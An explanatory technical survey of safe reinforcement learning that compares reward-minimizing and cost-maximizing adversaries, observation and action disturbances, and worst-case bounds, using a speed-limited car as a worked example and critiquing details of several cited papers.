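# Cost-maximizing and reward-minimizing adversaries in safe reinforcement learning

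## Constrained agents, disturbances and adversaries

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and designers choose it so that a high total means the task went well. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also stay within limits on speed, collisions or anything else its designers consider hazardous, even when that reduces its reward.

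Constrained agents often learn in simulation. Outside it, sensors drift, motors fall short of their commands, and wind or people push the machine, so an agent that kept its limits in the simulator may break them. One way to prepare for this is to add an adversary, a second policy or optimizer that chooses disturbances within a fixed budget. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where reward is the only score, the adversary usually tries to lower the agent's total reward. A constrained agent must also keep a separate cost below a limit, and an adversary that minimizes reward may not find the disturbances that raise this cost.

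### Reward, cost and the limit

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward r at each step. A CMDP adds a cost c at each step and a limit κ on the expected total cost. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which cost is never negative, so good behaviour later in an episode cannot cancel an earlier violation.

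A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Write R(π) for its expected total reward, or return, and C(π) for its expected total cost:

R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · r_t ]  and  C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · c_t ]

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. Where episodes have a fixed length, researchers can drop it and simply add up the steps. The agent's problem is then to

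maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ.

Both quantities are averages over many episodes, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed κ in some episodes. With κ = 25, for example, a policy that incurs a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half is within the limit. The constraint rules out violations with probability 1 only when κ = 0 and the cost is never negative.

In a CMDP, "cost" is a signal that records constraint violation, but control engineers tend to use the word for whatever they are minimizing, which makes it the negative of reward. Both senses can appear in a single paper. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, define a CMDP cost that records hazards, and shortly afterwards a control "cost function" that scores how well a system reaches its goal. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning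 and Constrained MDPs* (2025) even describes CMDP costs as "negative rewards". An adversary that "maximizes cost" therefore lowers task return in the control sense but causes violations in the CMDP sense. From here on, cost means only the signal that records constraint violation.

### How the Lagrange multiplier rises and falls

Ordinary learning algorithms maximize one number. Lagrangian training gives them one by charging the agent for cost at an adjustable price λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

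max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of  R(π) − λ · (C(π) − κ)

For any fixed λ this amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r − λc, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out. The algorithm still has to find the right λ. It estimates C(π) from recent episodes and applies the update

λ ← max(0, λ + K · (C(π) − κ)),

where K is a small positive step size. When cost is above the limit, λ rises and the next round of learning puts more weight on avoiding cost. When cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero, and the agent is freer to pursue reward. Suppose κ = 25, K = 0.01 and recent episodes cost 40 on average. Then λ goes up by 0.15. If the average later drops to 20, λ comes down by 0.05 at each update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

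When the limit κ is zero, C(π) − κ can never be negative, so this update can raise λ or leave it unchanged but cannot lower it. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit to zero for the Lagrangian agents in its comparison.

Stooke and colleagues traced a known weakness of the update to its form. λ is in effect a running sum of past excesses over the limit, so it keeps growing until cost falls back to the limit, by which time the penalty is larger than necessary. Cost then drops well below the limit, λ shrinks, and the agent gradually exceeds the limit again. They saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the environments in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that move among hazards.

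Their remedy uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a method from engineering. It computes λ from the running sum, the current excess and the latest increase in cost, so the penalty reacts sooner and the swings shrink. Liu and colleagues trained their main agents this way. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the instability "a broadly recognized challenge" for methods with a single multiplier. If training stops at a bad point in the cycle, the agent may be over its limit before any adversary disturbs it, so an attack result means little without the same agent's undisturbed cost for comparison.

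Many of these algorithms also learn a critic, a function that predicts the future reward or cost of taking an action in a state. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for reward and cost, because λ may change too quickly for a single critic to learn the combined signal. An attacker with access to both critics can use either one to choose its disturbances.

### Where a disturbance can enter

At each step, the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, groups disturbances by where they act in this loop.

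An observation disturbance changes what the agent sees but not the true state, so it can cause harm only through the action the agent chooses based on the false observation. The budget is the maximum distance between the true and false observations, which Liu and colleagues call ε. In their experiments, no single entry of the observation may change by more than ε, which is 0.05 for a simulated car and 0.025 for a drone and for a four-legged robot called Ant.

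An action disturbance slightly changes the agent's action after the agent chooses it, as when a motor responds inaccurately. The natural budget is the largest allowed gap between the chosen action and the executed one.

External forces act directly on the body or its surroundings. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the general form as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, d_t), where x is the state, u is the agent's control and d is a disturbance from a bounded set. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, d is a push on a simulated robot's torso, and the budget is the largest push the adversary may apply.

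A disturbance of the transition dynamics alters the rule that produces the next state. It might change a robot's mass or the friction of the floor. Gu and colleagues give the example of a torso length that changes from 0.3 to 0.5. The budget is a range around each parameter's normal value. Theorists who work directly with transition probabilities instead allow any model within a given statistical divergence of the normal one.

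Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, object that such a neighbourhood suits passive mismatch, such as that between a simulator and the real machine, but doesn't capture disturbances that respond to the agent. In their example, a car is merging into a busy lane, and other drivers may block it if it merges aggressively or close the gap if it hesitates. They therefore give the adversary its own policy, which picks an action in each state and so helps determine the next state.

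Budgets in different channels, such as a sensor error of 0.05 and a push on the torso, have no common scale, so a fair comparison of two adversaries needs the same channel and the same budget. It should also give them the same information, because an adversary with less information could do less with the same budget. The adversary in Rao and colleagues' setting sees the agent's action before choosing its own, and the strongest attackers in Liu and colleagues' experiments use the agent's policy and critics of it.

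### Attacking an agent and training one

An attack tests a trained agent whose policy stays fixed. The adversary searches within its budget for a harmful disturbance, and the researcher compares the agent's cost and return with and without it. Liu and colleagues used the same trained weights and environment random seeds for every attacker, so that differences in the results came from the attackers. Such a test gives only a lower bound on the agent's vulnerability, because an attack may fail either because the agent is safe or because the search was too weak.

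In adversarial training the agent goes on learning while the adversary disturbs it. Writing ν for the adversary's rule for choosing disturbances, and R(π, ν) and C(π, ν) for the return and cost of policy π when ν acts on it, the goal is to

maximize R(π, ν) subject to C(π, ν) ≤ κ, for every ν within the budget.

No algorithm can run every adversary ν, so in practice one adversary represents the rest. Liu and colleagues repeatedly collect episodes with the adversary active, update the policy with the Lagrangian method, and then update the adversary against the new policy. They start with a small ε and increase it during training, because a strong adversary early on can stop the agent from exploring at all. Rao and colleagues train a controller and a disturbance policy together, each by gradient steps against the other.

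Attacking a fixed policy shows which failures an adversary can cause in it. Adversarial training changes the policy, so testing whether the training helped requires attacking the finished policy again, including with adversaries not used in training.

### The objectives compared

One of the objectives depends on a safety margin g(s), which measures how far state s is from the unsafe set. It is positive when the agent is safe and negative when it has broken the constraint. In the table, π is the agent's current policy and ν ranges over all adversaries within the budget.

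| Adversary | Aim | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-minimizing | Lower return | min over ν of R(π, ν) |
| Cost-maximizing | Raise cost | max over ν of C(π, ν) |
| Margin-minimizing | Lower the smallest margin along the trajectory | min over ν of [ min over t of g(s_t) ] |
| Reward-maximizing attack | Raise return | max over ν of R(π, ν) |
| Combined, Lagrangian | Lower return and raise cost, at price λ | min over ν of R(π, ν) − λ · C(π, ν) |
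| Combined, penalty above the limit | Lower return and raise cost beyond κ | min over ν of R(π, ν) − λ · max(0, C(π, ν) − κ) |
| Separate pair | One adversary for each score | min over ν₁ of R(π, ν₁); max over ν₂ of C(π, ν₂) |

The cost-maximizing and reward-maximizing formulas are from Liu and colleagues. The margin formula comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Rao and colleagues build on. This branch of control theory treats safety as a game between controller and disturbance. Its central object is the robust invariant set, the states from which some policy can stay safe under any disturbance within the budget. This set is also called the "viability kernel" or "maximal robust safe set".

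Rao and colleagues use the Lagrangian combination for the adversaries in their Lagrangian baselines, so the adversary's objective changes as λ changes during training. The penalty version and the separate pair come from Ganguly and colleagues, who hold λ fixed at a high value in the penalty. They write the constraint as a utility that must stay above a threshold b, which the table restates as a cost that must stay below κ.

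### A car with a speed limit

A small example makes it possible to work through these objectives by hand. A car drives for 100 steps. At step t it commands a speed u_t, and a disturbance d_t, anywhere between −0.2 and +0.2, changes the result:

v_t = u_t + d_t

The car receives a reward equal to its actual speed v_t. It incurs a cost of 1 if v_t is above 1.0 and 0 otherwise, so a speed of exactly 1.0 is allowed. The cost limit κ is 0. Without discounting, the return is the sum of the 100 actual speeds, and the total cost is the number of steps spent above 1.0. The safety margin at each step is 1.0 − v_t. The term d_t can represent a gust of wind or an error in carrying out the command, since the arithmetic is the same.

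The car is a simplified version of tasks used in experiments. In the Run task of Liu and colleagues, simulated robots earn reward for running fast between two boundaries and incur cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed threshold. Rao and colleagues use eight speed-limit tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, where reward grows with forward speed. They add pushes to the robot's torso that can send it over the limit or knock it down. The car cannot fall, and its speed at one step does not affect the next step.

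## Adversaries that lower task return

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known reward-minimizing adversary in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They observed that an error in a simulator acts on a robot much like an unwanted force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the robot meets extra forces at its feet, against the direction of motion. They reasoned that an agent that could handle any force within a set limit should also handle unanticipated errors in mass or friction. Since nobody can try every force, they trained a second policy to look for harmful ones.

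### A game with one payoff

At each step both policies see the state. The agent chooses an action, the adversary chooses a force, and the environment returns a single reward r. The agent receives r and the adversary receives −r. Because the two payoffs always add up to zero, game theorists call this a zero-sum game. The agent's problem is

max over π of [ min over ν of R(π, ν) ].

The inner minimum is the return of policy π against its worst adversary, and the outer maximum picks the policy for which that worst case is best. Under suitable conditions, which include letting the players randomize, the order of the two operations makes no difference:

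max over π, min over ν, of R(π, ν)  =  min over ν, max over π, of R(π, ν)

A pair of policies that reaches this value is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own policy.

Computing the equilibrium exactly is too expensive for a robot with continuous states and actions. Pinto and colleagues approximate it by training the two policies in turns:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes with both policies active, and update the agent to raise return. Do this for a set number of updates.
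2. Hold the agent fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary to lower return, again for a set number of updates.
3. Go back to step 1.

The adversary has to keep learning because an agent that always faces the same pushes could learn to counter only those. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same alternating loop to train a flight controller.

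This setting is fairly simple because it has only one payoff. Once the agent is fixed, it is part of the adversary's environment, and the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −r. Any standard algorithm can be used, and Pinto and colleagues use the same one for both players. The worst case is also well defined. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved that a fixed policy's value under its worst observation adversary can be computed by repeating one update rule until the estimates converge. A CMDP has two totals, R and C, so a single minimization over adversaries no longer gives the worst case for both.

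The method also needs no cost function, which may be its main practical advantage. The designer doesn't have to define a hazard in advance, as long as the hazard lowers the task return. In one of Pinto and colleagues' tasks, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart, while an adversary that learns only from the reward pushes the pole. When the cart stood still and the pole was already leaning, the adversary learned to push it further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up to stay underneath, and could run out of track. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the agent could have slowed the cart down.

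With neural networks, the objective lacks the convenient structure that the theory assumes, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that the equilibrium can be prohibitively hard to find. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites earlier findings of instability even in linear systems with quadratic objectives. It also relays a criticism that matters more for safety, which is that the method does not model risk explicitly and so cannot avoid catastrophic events. A rare disaster may have little effect on an average such as R(π, ν).

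### Disturbing the action

Pinto and colleagues' adversary needs a simulator in which it can apply forces to chosen points on the robot. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) instead lets the adversary interfere with the agent's action. It defines two versions, and in each a single number α between 0 and 1 limits how much the adversary can interfere.

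In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. This resembles a sudden shove. In the noisy version, the environment always executes a blend,

(1 − α) · a + α · b,

where a is the agent's action and b the adversary's. This is closer to a constant force, such as the effect of a robot being heavier than expected.

The two versions have different guarantees. For the probabilistic version, Tessler and colleagues proved that some deterministic policy is optimal and that the max-min and min-max values are equal even when neither player randomizes. They also gave an algorithm that converges to the equilibrium by repeatedly solving for the agent's best response to the current adversary and then improving the adversary by one step. In the noisy version, the agent may need to randomize, and the two values can differ if it does not. Their experiments use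 neural networks instead of exact computation, and they say the result should then be considered a heuristic. Because the game has a single payoff, the experiments need only one critic, trained on the combined behaviour of both players, to supply the learning signal for both.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, remove the separate adversary altogether. Their disturbance δ is added to the action, and no component of it may exceed ε. An ordinary critic Q(s, a) learns by setting its estimate equal to the reward now plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Nie and colleagues put the worst disturbance inside that update:

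Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · E[ min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q(s′, a′ + δ) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ the agent's next action. Each estimate includes the worst disturbance at the following step, so repeated updates account for worst-case disturbances through the whole episode. The estimates provably converge to the policy's value under its optimal adversary, and improving the policy against this critic provably never lowers its worst-case value. In practice, the algorithm searches for δ by gradient descent and trains the policy on a weighted mix of this critic and an ordinary one. When the two critics' gradients conflict, it removes the conflicting part of each. The evaluation, like those of Pinto and Tessler, reports return but no separate safety cost.

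### Restraining the adversary

Pinto and colleagues warned that very large adversarial forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from doing the task. An agent that fails whatever it does gets no useful signal about how to improve.

The simplest remedy is to give the adversary a small budget. Tessler and colleagues settled on α = 0.1, and for the probabilistic version they gave the agent ten updates for each of the adversary's. Giving the adversary more updates than the agent made performance worse, although their theory predicts no difference for this version. They note that the agent also received fewer updates in that test, so the adversary's strength may not fully explain the result. Their probabilistic method did worse than ordinary training on the pole-balancing task, possibly because the adversary was too strong for that task.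 Nie and colleagues later found a much larger loss on the four-legged Ant, where agents trained by Tessler's methods earned 705 without any disturbance, compared with 5,548 for ordinary training.

Other work modifies the game between agent and adversary. *Bounded Rationality Curricula* rewards both for keeping their policies partly random. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) addresses the related problem that an adversary can select unrealistically hard conditions because the realistic range is not known exactly.

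Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, put the size of the disturbance into the objective. By "cost" they mean the control engineer's kind, or control cost. Their adversary maximizes a ratio:

expected total control cost / expected total squared disturbance

If the adversary doubles every push, the denominator becomes four times as large, so the change benefits the adversary only if control cost more than quadruples. The controller's objective is unaffected because, for a given adversary, the ratio changes only the size of the controller's learning steps, not their direction. Lee and Lee still cap the force, but the adversary now has less incentive to push at the maximum.

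Lee and Lee tested their method on two balancing tasks, using twenty random seeds for each method. In the harder task, a two-link pendulum, a fall ends the episode and adds a penalty of 10. Under a constant sideways force of 4, their controllers fell in 8% of episodes, while the five main comparison methods fell in 54% to 100%. The advantage disappeared on the single pendulum, which has no early termination. Their undisturbed control cost there was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for an adversary trained in Pinto's way without the ratio. They list the reason for this contrast as an open question and claim no formal robustness guarantee.

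The test forces were constant, so these fall rates are not worst cases. Safety requirements also usually cover every disturbance within the budget, but an adversary that keeps its forces small may never try a full-strength push, even if only such a push breaks the constraint.

### The maximum action difference attack

An adversary used in training must leave the agent able to learn, but an attack on a trained agent can be as strong as its budget allows. Zhang and colleagues designed two such attacks on observations. One, the maximum action difference attack, has become a standard baseline, and Liu and colleagues use it to represent attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning.

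It follows from a bound that Zhang and colleagues proved. Let D be the largest change that any allowed false observation can make to the agent's action distribution. They measure it by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Then

largest loss of value ≤ M · D,

where M depends on the discount factor and the largest possible reward. An agent whose actions barely respond to false observations therefore cannot lose much. Turning this around, the attack searches for the observation ŝ that changes the action distribution most:

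max over ŝ of KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Many continuous-control agents choose a mean action and add random noise of fixed size. For these agents, the formula amounts to finding the false observation that moves the mean action furthest, relative to the noise.

Neither the reward nor a critic appears in this formula. Zhang and colleagues designed it this way because attacks that follow a critic fail when the critic is poor. As a result, the attack does not minimize return. Their bound implies that a small change in action does little harm, but not that a large change does much. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99, M is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no policy can lose more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.01.

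Suppose one false observation makes the car with a speed limit command 0.2 more than it otherwise would, and another makes it command 0.2 less. The first raises return and the second lowers it, but both get the same score because the attack measures the size of the change and not its direction.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, how much the maximum action difference attack lowered return varied widely between environments. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, it reduced an ordinary agent's average return from 4,620 to 4,469, about the same as random noise did (4,480). Their other attack, Robust Sarsa, learns a critic for the fixed agent and then picks the observation that leads to the action with the lowest predicted return. It reduced the same agent's return to 914. On a simulated humanoid, maximum action difference reduced return from 5,271 to 1,140, and Robust Sarsa reduced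 it to 1,036. A weak result for maximum action difference against a constrained agent is therefore poor evidence about reward-minimizing adversaries in general. A critic-based attack such as Robust Sarsa would be more representative.

### When lower return brings violations

Suppose the car commands a speed of 1.0 at every step. A reward-minimizing adversary sets the disturbance to −0.2 throughout, which lowers return from 100 to 80, and the car never breaks the limit. A disturbance of +0.2 would make the car break the limit at all 100 steps, but it would also raise return to 120, so this adversary avoids it. If a violation left reward unchanged, as when a delivery robot brushes past someone without losing time, the adversary would neither gain nor lose by causing it and could find it only by accident.

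The result changes if breaking the limit ends the episode. The adversary would then push the car just above 1.0 at the first step, leaving a return of barely more than 1, whereas slowing the car would have left 80. Ending the episode early lowers the return here because the car would have earned positive reward on the remaining steps. In a task where the reward is negative at every step, ending early can raise the return. Lee and Lee's control cost is never negative, so without the penalty of 10, a fall would only prevent further cost.

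Early endings also make total cost harder to interpret. The car in this example has a total cost of 1, which looks much better than the 100 it could have accumulated over a full episode. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) makes the same point about attacks that cut episodes short, and reports violations per step and the rate of early termination alongside total cost.

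An unsafe event can also reduce future reward without ending the episode. A walking robot that has fallen over earns little for forward speed, so an adversary that minimizes return should learn to trip it. This incentive applies only to events that disable the agent. In Rao and colleagues' speed-limit tasks, an adversary that minimizes return has a reason to knock the robot down but not to make it exceed the limit.

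The last case is a reward that already penalizes violations. Suppose the car loses p for every step it spends above the speed limit of 1.0. At a commanded speed of 1.0, the adversary can slow the car so that it earns 0.8 per step, or push it just over the limit so that it earns slightly more than 1.0 − p. The adversary chooses the violation once p exceeds 0.2. At a commanded speed of 0.9, slowing the car leaves it only 0.7, so p has to exceed 0.3. A penalty of 0.4 is enough to make the adversary choose the violation at every commanded speed up to 1.0 from which it can push the car over the limit.

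The penalty must therefore exceed any reward the adversary could remove by safer means, and in a realistic task the designer seldom knows that amount beforehand. The designer must also define what counts as a violation, which gives up the advantage of needing no cost function. An adversary whose payoff includes λ times the cost faces a similar trade-off.

Researchers often build constrained tasks so that none of these conditions holds. In Liu and colleagues' Circle task, the agent earns reward for running around a circle but must stay inside a region smaller than that circle, so it can earn more by leaving. The Run task rewards speed but also limits it. A limit that the agent could obey without losing reward would be a poor test of a constrained learning algorithm. But when breaking the limit earns more reward, an adversary that lowers return may well be steering the agent back towards safety.

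## Adversaries paid for constraint cost

The most direct way to look for constraint violations is to use an adversary that maximizes the constraint cost. It pushes the car over its speed limit of 1.0 whenever it can, even though speeding raises the return, because its objective doesn't include return. The designer therefore doesn't have to work out how large a reward penalty for violations must be.

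Liu and colleagues argue that cost should take priority over reward because violating a constraint may be catastrophic, while losing some reward is not. They measure an attack's effectiveness by how much it raises cost, C(π, ν) − C(π).

They also give a reason to expect that small disturbances can push a well-optimized agent over its limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and the agent's policy has an average cost of 3, while an unsafe policy earns more reward at an average cost of 13. An agent that followed the unsafe policy in 20% of episodes and the original policy in the rest would have an average cost of 5, which satisfies the constraint, and would earn more reward, so the original policy was not optimal. By this argument, whenever breaking the limit earns more reward, the best policy uses up its whole cost allowance, and any disturbance that adds cost then breaks the constraint. The proof assumes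 that a policy can pick a behaviour at random at the start of each episode. Trained agents may also be further below the limit than the theory suggests. With a limit of 5, Liu and colleagues' ordinary agents had average costs between 0 and 4.6 without disturbances, depending on the task.

### The maximum cost attacker

Liu and colleagues' maximum cost attacker, ν_MC, is the observation adversary that maximizes the constraint cost C(π, ν). They proved that, for a fixed agent, a deterministic ν_MC always exists and no randomized adversary achieves a higher cost.

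A cost critic, Q_c(s, a), estimates the expected cumulative cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. It learns by the same update as a reward critic, with cost in place of reward.

At every step of an episode, the attacker then searches for the allowed observation ŝ that leads to the action with the highest predicted cost:

max over ŝ within ε of s, of E[ Q_c(s, a) ], with a drawn from π at ŝ.

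The search works as follows:

1. Start with the true observation s as the candidate.
2. Feed the candidate to the policy, and use the critic to predict the cost of the resulting action in the true state.
3. Follow the gradient back through the critic and the policy, and change the candidate slightly in the direction that raises the predicted cost.
4. If the candidate has left the budget, move it back to the nearest allowed observation.
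5. Repeat, for at most 200 rounds, until the changes become negligible.

The critic always evaluates the action in the true state, partly because its predictions may be unreliable for unfamiliar states. A search takes less than 10 milliseconds. The update printed in the paper subtracts the gradient, which would lower the predicted cost. This is probably a misprint, since the attack raised cost sharply in the experiments. An implementation needs to add the gradient instead.

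A more important limitation is that Q_c predicts the cost if the disturbance stops after the current step. This makes no difference for the car with a speed limit, because its speed at one step doesn't affect its speed at the next, but it matters when small effects accumulate. For example, suppose a vehicle is 0.45 metres from the edge of its lane and a false observation can make it drift 0.1 metres per step. Five drifts in a row would take it out of its lane, but the undisturbed agent would steer back after any single drift. An accurate critic therefore predicts zero cost for every false observation, and the search has no gradient to follow.

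### What the worst case guarantees

Suppose the agent stays within its limit against the true maximizer ν_MC. Then for every ν within the budget,

C(π, ν) ≤ C(π, ν_MC) ≤ κ.

The first inequality follows from the definition of a maximum. Conversely, if C(π, ν_MC) is above κ, at least one allowed disturbance breaks the constraint. Comparing C(π, ν_MC) with κ is therefore enough to determine whether the policy is safe under that budget. The guarantee covers only the expected total cost, and only disturbances in the same channel and budget. A policy can also satisfy it without being useful, as a car that never moves would.

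A test against a reward-minimizing adversary ν_R gives no such guarantee. The test may show that C(π, ν_R) ≤ κ, but ν_R is chosen to minimize return, so its cost does not bound the cost under other disturbances. The test does give a lower bound on return, because the agent earns at least as much against every disturbance in the budget as it does against ν_R.

A car that commands a speed of 1.2 has zero cost against the reward-minimizing adversary, which slows it to exactly 1.0, but it would break the limit at every step if there were no disturbance. A test without disturbances would catch this car. A car that commands 1.0 would pass both tests, but it breaks the limit under any positive disturbance. Only commands of 0.8 or less pass against the cost-maximizing adversary, and these are exactly the commands that are safe under every allowed disturbance.

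### A bound for the whole episode

Liu and colleagues also derived a limit on the damage that doesn't require finding the worst disturbance. It depends on the policy's smoothness, L. If the observation changes by a distance x, the action distribution may change by at most L·x in total variation. For an agent that meets its limit when undisturbed, and for any adversary with budget ε,

C(π, ν) ≤ κ + 2LεC_m · [ 1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)² ] · [ p + γ/(1−γ) ].

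Here C_m is the largest possible cost of a single step, and p is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The product Lε limits how far the adversary can shift the agent's behaviour at each step. If Lε is zero, the adversary can add no cost, and halving it at least halves the extra cost the bound allows. A designer can therefore reduce the worst case by training a smoother policy, without knowing what the adversary will do.

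The bound is numerically very loose, however. With γ = 0.995 and κ = 5, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the total discounted cost can never exceed 200 under any policy. The bound drops below 200 only if Lε is less than about 0.0012, and it limits the extra cost to 1 only if Lε is at most about 0.000012. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the extra cost it allows goes to zero as L or ε does, but this shows only that the bound is exact when the adversary has no influence.

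They also conclude from the role of p in their analysis that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but p hardly affects this bound. With γ = 0.995, the last bracket is 199 when p is 0 and 200 when p is 1.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) proves a related bound for teams of agents. Its attack raises the team's total safety cost, whereas earlier attacks on teams mainly lowered the shared reward. The bound on the added cost grows in proportion to ε and to the square of the number of agents whose observations the attacker can alter. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest that altering more agents' observations may do more harm than using larger disturbances. However, the bound is an upper limit and does not show that actual harm grows this way.

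Their attack also has to account for teammates that compensate. If a false observation sends one drone towards another, the second drone can move away. The attacker therefore looks for the compromised agents' joint action with the highest predicted cost after the other agents make their best response within a limited range. It then searches for false observations that produce those actions.

### Worst-case cost without a trained attacker

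The lane example showed that a critic can miss harm that builds up over several disturbances. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, put the adversary's future choices inside the critic's update, as Nie and colleagues did for return. Their worst-case cost Bellman operator is

Q(s, a) ← c(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ],

where Ω(s′) is the set of actions that the agent could take in s′ if an adversary replaced its observation with any other in the budget. In the lane example, the states nearest the edge acquire a positive predicted cost first. Repeated updates then carry that cost back to states several drifts away. Liu and colleagues use an equivalent update in the proof of their guarantee, but Xu and colleagues train a critic with it.

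To find Ω without training an attacker, Xu and colleagues pass the whole range of allowed observations through the policy network, one layer at a time. This technique, called convex relaxation, gives a lower and an upper bound for each component of the action. They treat every action within these bounds as reachable. The agent then learns under a Lagrangian constraint that keeps the worst-case predicted cost below the cost limit.

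The loss function printed in the paper does not match the operator. Its training target is

c + γ · min over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′).

Suppose the current cost is 0, γ is 0.99, and the adversary can induce an action with a predicted cost of either 0 or 20. The operator gives a target of 19.8, while the printed loss gives 0. A critic trained on the printed loss would estimate future cost as if every later disturbance were the most harmless one available. Xu and colleagues take a maximum over the first action when they compute the final worst-case value, but that cannot correct the estimates for later steps.

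The minimum probably comes from earlier work on reward. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) has a very similar operator, in which a minimum is correct because the worst attack on return leads to the lowest reward. Xu and colleagues cite that work for convex relaxation, and their appendix proof uses the minimum and has the symbol R in place of the cost. The appendix also describes the relaxed estimate as a lower bound on the worst-case value, which would be right for reward. For cost, the relaxed estimate is a conservative upper bound, because allowing extra actions can only raise the maximum.

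These errors don't invalidate the operator. The proof that repeated updates converge works equally well with a maximum. The pseudocode also selects the "worst action", which fits the operator better than the printed loss. However, it is not entirely clear which version produced the paper's results.

Xu and colleagues designed the method for disturbances that build up over time, where each can differ from the previous one only by a limited amount that gradually grows. The operator allows any disturbance within ε at each step, regardless of the previous one, so it covers abrupt sequences as well as gradual ones that stay within ε. The theory also assumes a deterministic policy, but the agents in the experiments add random noise to their actions.

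### Paying the adversary for collisions

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply a cost-only payoff to a simulated car making a left turn across oncoming traffic. The agent observes its own speed and heading and the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles, and it chooses an acceleration. At each step its reward is

r = v / v_max − c,

where v is its speed and c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The adversary, which alters the observations, receives only c.

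Fan and colleagues object to the usual zero-sum design because a driving reward also covers efficiency and comfort, and an adversary can lower those without causing an accident. Even their simple reward has this problem, because a car that stands still for one step instead of driving at full speed loses as much reward as it would in a collision. Unless a collision also ends the episode, an adversary that minimizes return could gain more by holding the car back for several steps than by making it crash.

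With separate payoffs, the agent and the adversary play a general-sum game. A disturbance that makes the car both faster and more likely to crash can raise both payoffs. The zero-sum result that maximizing and minimizing can be done in either order therefore doesn't apply, and training may reach different outcomes from different starting points.

The adversary is itself a reinforcement learning policy. It chooses a target acceleration, and a gradient search then finds a false observation that brings the agent's action as close as possible to that target. Because the adversary learns from episodes in which its attack continues, its critic can account for later disturbances, unlike the maximum cost attacker's critic. In one test episode that Fan and colleagues examined, four other agents crashed around steps 15 to 20, after several disturbances that each had a small effect.

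Fan and colleagues also use the adversary's critic to train the agent. One constraint requires the agent, when its observations are undisturbed, to choose actions to which this critic assigns a low collision value. Another keeps the agent's actions similar with and without the disturbance. The collision constraint applies only to undisturbed observations, so meeting it does not guarantee that the agent will avoid collisions under the worst-case disturbance.

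The strongest competing method in their main comparison had already trained against an adversary that aimed for collisions, but that adversary planned only one step ahead. The improvement over that method is therefore better evidence for planning further ahead and for the added constraints than for replacing reward with cost.

### When the cost is always zero

A cost signal is often zero until the moment of violation. If a critic has seen only zero costs, predicting zero everywhere fits its data perfectly, and the attacker has no gradient to follow. An adversary that learns by trial and error has the same difficulty. If its early, mostly random disturbances cause a violation in one episode out of 10,000, it will need about 10,000 episodes on average to receive its first nonzero reward, and more against a safer agent.

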